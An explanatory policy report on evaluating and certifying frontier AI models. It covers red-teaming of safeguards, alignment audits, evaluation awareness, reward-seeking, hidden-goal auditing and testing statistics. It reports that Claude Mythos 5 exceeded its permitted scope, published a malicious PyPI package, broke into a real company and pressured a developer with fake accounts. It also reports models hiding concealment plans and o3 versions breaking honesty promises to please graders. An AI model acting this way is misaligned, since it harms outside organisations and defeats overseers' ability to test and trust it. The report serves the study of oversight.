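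Even the claim about effort holds only for the methods the testers tried and the version of the safeguards they attacked. A safeguard may also not be working at all, in which case an attacker needs little ingenuity to get past it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, and that it retrospectively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk.

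Developers can also check their safeguards against real incidents. In four cases, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that ran without the safeguards used on released models. Anthropic then examined whether those safeguards would have helped. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents, and a separate filter for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

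### Does the model pursue aims of its own?

Alignment is harder to test because a claim that a model is aligned covers what it tends to do in every situation it may meet. Testers write scenarios in which misbehaviour would help the model, such as a task it can finish only by breaking a rule. Another AI model often plays the user. A grader, usually also a model, scores the transcripts, and people read the worst of them. If the tested model behaves well throughout, the testers infer that it will behave well elsewhere.

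This inference failed for Mythos 5. In the worst of the four incidents Anthropic examined, the model's task was to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

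Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before release, but the audit "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Such an exercise is easy to think of now, but it is much harder to list the other situations that nobody has thought of yet.

The UK institute then saw similar behaviour in its own tests, where it had deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve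 malicious code. The audits before release had missed this failure because they did not include the setting in which it was common, so running more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

Even finding past misbehaviour can take several attempts. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access, which the company had overlooked. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had a model review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

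Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so the newer models' correct statements are not enough to treat their actions as harmless.

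### How often do models recognise a test?

The invented developer's model's output sometimes includes statements that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can recognize this by showing them transcripts from both tests and real use and asking which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

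In April 2026, researchers who examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos found evaluation awareness in 7.6 percent of sampled turns, according to the certification company AI CERTs. They also found plans for concealment that did not appear in the model's text. The 2025 score and the 2026 rate can't be read as a trend, because the score measures how well a model can spot a test when asked to, while the rate measures how often signs of awareness appear. Neither measures how often awareness changed a model's behavior.

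In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. Researchers can leave out transcripts in which a model mentions the test, as Anthropic did when it chose the main case studies for a set of audits. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic's researchers admitted that leaving out these transcripts was far from enough.

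Models may also change what they admit depending on who they expect to see the answer. When Anthropic's investigators questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident, it was more willing to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

Specialists with access to the same incident can disagree about what an improvement means. Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and both saw newer models do better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the newer models recognised the evaluation. If a law accepted the better score as proof, a model that recognised the evaluation would get the same credit as one whose training had improved.

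AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Evaluation awareness mainly threatens the audits. AISI's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

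### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can pass a well-designed test for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards, a tendency that Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell these two models apart by observing their behaviour.

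Højmark's team, from the evaluation company Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.
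4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

The researchers used documents because a capable model might treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test and do whatever the evaluator seemed to want.

They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the rates were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

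The same trend appeared on trivial matters, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its response to users' and developers' preferences changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, an open model trained to cheat shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

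The o3 results show that training can produce, as a side effect, a model that passes alignment tests in order to please a grader, and an ordinary test would not reveal this. The results come from unfinished versions of an older model and do not show that any released model behaves this way. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. Even the new method can miss this behaviour, since some models recognised the reward-seeking tests and adjusted their answers.

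Passing a test is useful evidence that a model is trustworthy only if trustworthy models are more likely to pass than untrustworthy ones. Suppose 95 percent of trustworthy models and 20 percent of untrustworthy ones would pass a test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is trustworthy by nearly five. If the untrustworthy models have learned to please graders and also pass 95 percent of the time, a pass does not change the odds. Under that assumption, the invented developer's 30,000 clean results would not change them either.

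### Searching for an aim that someone has planted

Researchers can check an auditing method by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking auditors to find it. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one such experiment, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. Other teams, who did not know the aim, investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of its training data.

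Three of the four teams found the hidden aim, and the one that failed had no access to the training data. This is encouraging for a developer that audits its own model with full access. An outsider who can only chat with the model is in a position closer to that of the team that failed.

The experiment involved only one model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to compare auditing tools properly. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that displayed it and with documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

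An AI investigator, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each of these models and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each model and set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool has another AI model write many varied openings of plain text for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format.

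Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned it from documents. On those trained with example conversations, the tool helped only modestly, and the benefit largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. An auditor of a real model would not know whether it had a hidden aim or how that aim had arisen.

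The 58 percent figure is therefore not the chance that an audit would catch a real hidden aim. A stronger investigator with more time might do better than Haiku 4.5. But the experiment also made success easier than it would be in a real audit, because every target had something to find and an investigator could make nine false accusations alongside one correct one and still count as successful. A real auditor may be examining a safe model, so false accusations matter, and an auditor who finds nothing has to decide what that means.

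### What can interpretability certify?

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity. In principle, this could reveal evaluation awareness, since a model that behaves well because it is being tested might still show internal signs of recognising the test. It could also help distinguish a model that has learned to please its grader from an honest one, because the two differ in how they reach their answers.

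The tools fall well short of this. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, tools that read or alter a model's internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into features that people can understand, helped little with any kind of model. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent, well below the rate for ordinary conversation.

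Part of the problem was how the investigator used the tools. Some tools surfaced relevant evidence that the investigator ignored, could not separate from noise, or failed to turn into a hypothesis. Better investigators may therefore get more out of existing tools.

In its more recent investigation of the PyPI incident, Anthropic had full access to its own model and knew exactly which transcript to study. Much of the most informative evidence came from rerunning the model from chosen points in that transcript with altered information. When the investigators made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. The interpretability analysis "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

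Investigators can use interpretability to find leads, support conclusions that other evidence already favours, and sometimes detect that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. They cannot yet use it to certify that a model has no hidden aim. Finding nothing in a model's internals has the same weakness as a clean behavioural test, because nobody knows how much the tools miss. Seth and Sankarapu's doubts about relying on these methods still look justified.

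### A whole risk argument under review

Developers combine all this evidence when they argue that a model's risk is acceptable. In its August report, Anthropic defended its rating for misalignment with eight main claims. One was that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company was "very unlikely". Four weaker claims supported it, about Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, the particular training of the current models, and its alignment tests.

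Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence unless they all fail together, as these might. A model that recognised tests could distort the alignment results, and earlier models that did the same could have made Anthropic's past experience look better than it was. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than it believed. It had also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

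METR published its review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

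The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not investigate the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR and Anthropic agree that the risk is low, but whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the standard of proof. If a court had to decide whether the risk was more likely than not to be low, METR's best guess would favour Anthropic. The same evidence would not be enough if the law required the developer to rule out misalignment with confidence.

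The best guess rested mostly on the models' limited capability, but capability is growing while the tests that measure it are saturating. If future models are no longer too weak to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic will need better evidence about safeguards and alignment just to keep the same rating.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing for herself, doubts that outsiders should focus on verifying such arguments yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it.

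### Where the science does better

Results are much more encouraging for failures that researchers can define and count. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and inventing claims that a source does not support, and had AI agents try to reduce each one in small open models.

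Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and train the target model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that damaged the model's general ability. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them entirely.

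For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. These results suggest that the models had not just learned to pass the tests. When agents worked on only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise. A regulator that wrote a single named test into law might therefore get models that did well on that test but not more broadly.

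The agents also beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures for which researchers had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair. The 28 researchers spent up to eight hours on an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

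Evidence from larger models is also encouraging. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind the PyPI incident, as measured by a new test it had kept out of training. The problem had generally declined across its released models. Once developers know what a failure looks like, they can often build a test for it and make it less frequent.

Failures that nobody has characterised are the difficult case. Chen and colleagues picked their ten partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns about research in which people have no such measure and must rely on judgement. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing assessment with systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that was not aligned. Anyone auditing such work would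 need to know how well experts can judge it.

A law could reasonably demand measured rates for known failures, under stated conditions and on tests that the developer did not train on. Confidence drops quickly when a claim reaches beyond what someone has measured, as the position in December 2026 shows:

| Claim | Best evidence | What would defeat the inference | Present confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
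| The model can do a particular dangerous task | It completes the task in a test | Cheating, or a task unlike the real one | High |
| The model cannot do a particular dangerous task | It fails after serious elicitation, and trends point the same way | Better elicitation, sandbagging or saturated tests | Moderate for tasks far beyond it, low near a threshold |
| Safeguards will stop casual misuse | Red-teamers need hours where they once needed minutes | A gap in coverage, or a method that spreads to ordinary users | Moderate |
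| Safeguards will stop a skilled, patient attacker | Layers of defence that raise the cost of an attack | The UK institute's testers found a way past every system they tried | Low |
| A known failure has become less common | Lower rates on hidden benchmarks and in varied conversations, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment | Evaluation awareness, or use unlike the tests | Fairly high within the tested conditions |
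| The model has no harmful hidden aim | Clean behavioural tests, audits and interpretability work | Evaluation awareness, grader-pleasing, or an aim that auditors miss | Low |
| Catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's mid-July 2026 models was low | Anthropic's risk report and the review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Greater capability than the tests detected | Moderate as a best guess, too low to rule misalignment out |

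## What would it take to certify a model as safe?

A regulator certifying a model that might cause a catastrophe would have to vouch for claims that nobody can yet make with much confidence, such as that the model has no harmful hidden aim. But regulators certify medicines and airliners every year despite uncertainty, and proposals for certifying AI usually borrow from how they do it.

### How drug approval works

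In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, describes how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The FDA had only 60 days to object. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Since then, companies have needed the FDA's explicit approval and have had to show that a drug is effective as well as safe.

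To show that a drug works, the company needs "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so a large difference in their health is probably due to the drug. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial plus confirming evidence.

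Safety has a separate test. The company must use all reasonably applicable methods to find out whether the drug is safe, and the FDA must refuse approval if the results do not show that it is. The agency judges safety by weighing the drug's risks against its benefits for a stated use, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill.

This system works partly because a pill is chemically the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, whereas an AI model might behave differently when it recognises a test. The harm from a drug also falls mostly on the people who take it, which usually gives the company and the FDA time to notice a mistake. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a later trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Drug regulators can tolerate some errors because they can correct them afterwards,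 but when the risk is catastrophic, the first error may do too much harm for a later correction to help.

AI testers have some advantages over drug researchers. They can copy a model, read everything it writes and rerun it thousands of times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a patient.

### How airliner certification works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any system failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance interprets as no more than about once in a billion flight hours. It also requires that no single fault be enough to cause a catastrophe.

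Regulators derived the number from rough arithmetic. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and they attributed about a tenth of these to failures of aircraft systems. They wanted new designs to have no more than that, or one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

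Nobody can test directly for a failure that occurs once in a billion flight hours, because a new airliner flies only a few thousand hours before certification. Engineers instead work out which smaller failures would have to happen together to cause it. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and can fly with any one of them. If each fails about once in a thousand hours, a rate engineers can easily measure, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

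However, failures sometimes share a cause. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems at once, and 112 people died.

A failure rate is harder to establish for software, because software does not wear out at a measurable rate and every copy has the same faults. The FAA therefore accepts a demanding development process instead of a failure rate. Engineers trace every requirement to code and back, and test the most critical code condition by condition. The billion-hour figure therefore does not come from testing software, the part of the aircraft that most resembles an AI model.

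*Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful and counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. The count leaves out the 346 people who died in Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the design, and Boeing's safety analysis had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction in the flight-control software. The record is still very good, but it depends on such assumptions being correct.

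Developers cannot yet divide a neural network into parts with separate jobs and known failure rates. They can, however, analyse the whole system around the network, where a catastrophe might require the model to attempt something harmful, a monitor to miss it and a sandbox to fail to contain it. But these failures may also be related. In the PyPI incident, the model mistakenly believed that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic's new monitor would have accepted that belief.

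Time is another difficulty. Certifying a new type of aircraft typically takes more than five years, whereas METR assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor three months later.

### What 30,000 clean tests can rule out

Without a design analysis, a certifier has to rely more on tests. The developer in the invented example ran 30,000 simulated tasks and saw no sabotage, and a certifier can calculate how much this result rules out.

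Suppose the model sabotages each task with the same probability, p, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, so the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value left is the one for which:

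(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Doctors know this as the "rule of three", and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to them in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

For 30,000 tests the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, a certifier who had only these tests could not rule out 100 acts of sabotage a day, though the true number may be zero.

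| Clean tests | Failure rate they leave room for | Failures at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |
| 110 billion | 1 in 36.5 billion | 1 a century |

To keep the expected number of failures to one a year, the developer would have to repeat its 30,000-task exercise every day for a century without a failure. One failure a year might be tolerable if the typical act of sabotage is a planted bug that a colleague finds the next morning, but it would not be if each failure could kill more than 50 people.

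Lawmakers could choose a different level of confidence, but this would have a fairly small effect. At 99 percent confidence, the 30,000 tests are consistent with up to about 150 failures a day. At 50 percent, which is roughly "more likely than not" for someone who started with no view, the limit is about 23. Moving from the ordinary civil standard to something near the criminal one therefore raises the limit less than sevenfold, while the developer's evidence falls short of showing a rate of one failure a year by a factor of more than 36,000.

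Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, showed that testing could not establish the low failure rates that aviation requires of software. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of running without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 of them.

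Butler and Finelli also considered the popular approach of having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. This would greatly improve reliability if the versions failed independently, but an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had already cast doubt on that. They had 27 students write the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. When developers use one AI model to monitor another, the two will probably share some failures too, particularly if they had similar training.

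Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, we should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For the invented developer, the next 30,000 tasks would arrive within 43 minutes of release.

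### When the tests differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of the tasks the model will be given. This is the weakest assumption, and running more tests does not make it more likely to hold.

The hypothetical developer may not have 30,000 independent tests. If it generated the tasks from 300 templates, and the model responds the same way to every task from a given template, the developer has only about 300 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

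The tests may also leave out the situation in which the model misbehaves, as the audits of Mythos 5 did. In the UK institute's tests, that model went beyond what it was allowed to do about one time in five. Suppose that one in a thousand real tasks had the same setting as the institute's tests, and none of the developer's tests did. The model would then misbehave about 200 times a day, twice as often as the bound allows. Another million of the developer's tests would lower the bound without changing how often the model misbehaves.

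Misuse breaks the assumption in a different way, because attackers do not pick their requests at random. Even if a model refuses all but one in a trillion versions of a dangerous request, somebody could still find one that works and post it online.

The hardest case for a certifier is a model that can distinguish tests from real use. Such a model has separate failure rates in tests and in real use, and testing measures only the first. If the failure rate in tests is zero, the model will pass them all, whether there are 30,000 or a billion. The invented developer's model sometimes produces text stating that it is being tested, so a certifier could not assume that the two rates are the same.

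### Can other evidence reduce the testing needed?

One reply is that an engineer who has studied a design, knows how the team works and has seen earlier versions run well already has grounds for confidence before testing, so the tests only need to add to that confidence.

Some prior confidence that a program has no faults at all can greatly reduce the testing needed. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) calculated the effect in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*. To apply their approach to the invented example, suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure, before any testing, that the model never sabotages a task, but has no idea how often it would if she is wrong. Her worst case is a model that sabotages about one task in n, which is rare enough to have a fair chance of passing n tests but common enough to do damage. Even then, after n clean tests, she should expect a failure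 rate of only about 0.04/n. Reducing this to one failure a year would take about 14 million clean tests. By the same calculation, an assessor who started from ignorance would need about 365 million.

Running fourteen million simulated tasks would be expensive but conceivable. The problem is justifying the 90 percent confidence before testing. A short test can leave someone very confident only if they were already very confident, and Littlewood and Strigini had warned that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, was too weak to justify confidence in extremely low failure rates, even when combined with tests.

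For a frontier model, that initial confidence would have to come from the developer's training methods, the behaviour of earlier models and interpretability. METR's reviewers looked at an argument of this kind from Anthropic and found it far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

The same method also shows how much a small suspicion can raise the estimated risk. Suppose the assessor gives a 1 percent chance to a model that behaves perfectly in every test but sabotages one real task in a thousand. Clean tests cannot lower that 1 percent, since this model would pass them all. After a billion clean tests, she should still expect about ten acts of sabotage a day, averaged over her uncertainty. To lower that estimate, she needs another kind of evidence, such as a way to make tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or a reliable way to read its aims from its internals.

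### Could a mathematical proof replace testing?

A proof covers every case, including those that no tester thought of. Programmers have used formal verification for decades to prove that a program has a particular property. They write the property as a specification in a precise logical language, and a computer checks each step of the proof that the program satisfies it.

Formal verification used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to find and fix bugs. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V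 chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

The conditions in the last sentence made the proof possible. "Memory error" has an exact meaning, but there is no comparable definition of a safe answer from a language model. A page on how a virus spreads may help a nurse or a terrorist. Whether it is harmful depends on who reads it, what else they know and what they do next, and none of this is in the model's weights or output. A specification of safety would need to describe the relevant part of the world mathematically and define exactly which outcomes are acceptable.

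David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the fullest proposal for such guarantees. Their approach has three components: a model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The guarantee can be a probability, so the proof need not rule out every conceivable accident. But the proof covers only what the world model includes. Even a perfect proof about a simulated power grid would not rule out a failure in the real grid that the simulation omitted.

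Proof already works for small networks with a narrow job. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) verified properties of networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. One property was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The inputs were a few distances, angles and speeds, so "near" and "from the left" could be written as ranges of numbers. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. A frontier model is vastly larger, and even if a proof method scaled perfectly, the certifier would still not know which property to prove.

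Formal proofs are probably more promising for the ordinary software around a model. Developers could prove that a sandbox blocks every network connection its settings forbid, or that nobody can copy the weights without two people's approval. Such proofs would be valuable, and a regulator could reasonably demand some of them. But they would not have prevented the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real company, if the sandbox correctly enforced settings that someone had gotten wrong.

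### Schemes for approving frontier models

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure in detail. It would apply to any model that a company plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power:

1. Before training, the company describes the model, forecasts its capabilities and agrees to safety and security measures. The regulator must authorise the training.
2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis. The company plans an experiment to meet each one.
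3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the company may deploy it and what precautions must continue.

Starting before training matters because a company can use a model internally, or have its weights stolen, without releasing it. The scheme also gives the regulator a running record of how capabilities developed, which a test at the end would not.

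The proposal is less definite about what goes into the certification basis. The major challenges it lists include producing the two things a certifier most needs: specific, demonstrable requirements that together guarantee a model is ready for release, and reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. The FAA developed its requirements over decades, largely by investigating crashes. An AI regulator would have to write most of its requirements before the accidents they are meant to prevent, so *Certified Safe* sensibly asks agencies and researchers to start improving evaluations and specifying these conditions now.

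Congress has mostly considered schemes that require a test without fixing a pass mark. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme. LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, puts the fine at $1 million or more a day. The programme would include classified evaluations and attempts to break safeguards using techniques at least as strong as those of real attackers. Developers would have to take the tests, and the government would report the results to them, but the bill does not set a score they must reach.

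An early 2026 proposal from Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. If the agency found a problem, it would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the result as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. The bill would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks. Similar wording caused trouble for California's SB 1047, where it helped define what a developer had to rule out. Mistakes would matter much less under Warner's bill, because the wording only determines which models the government gets to see.

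On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass a stronger bill by unanimous consent. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting. He said it gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

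The disagreement is about who decides whether a model is safe. Neither Warner's board nor Cruz's judges would start with an agreed measure of safety. The board could at least hire engineers, write a standard, and revise it when models began scoring near the maximum on a test. A judge would have to rule on whatever evidence the two sides brought.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published a framework the following week. Its six principles cover other harms from AI as well as catastrophic risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that she wants mandatory safety standards, developer accountability and continuous independent testing. Continuous testing improves on a single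 test before release because it could catch failures that appear only with new tools or new users. The framework sets out principles and leaves the required level of safety to later legislation or an agency.

Even a mandatory test can be weak in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposal centred on compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The FDA worked under a similar rule from 1938 to 1962, when a company could start selling a new drug if the agency did not object in time. Such a deadline puts the risk of delay on the public, but without one a slow agency could block a safe model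 by failing to finish its review.

Cruz is writing a bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that may have the best prospects. Semafor described it as the only viable option before 2027, although its text was not public. Any federal law that results may also determine what states can require, since the Senate draft that Stan described would override state AI laws.

### What standard does Washington apply now?

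While Congress debated, the executive branch started controlling releases. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the NSA to design a framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order calls the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that the order cited none.

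On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

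Nobody outside can say what standard Anthropic's models failed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It calls the decision arbitrary because there had been no formal testing and there was no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. If a successful jailbreak were the threshold, every frontier model would fail, since the UK institute's testers found a way past every system they tried.

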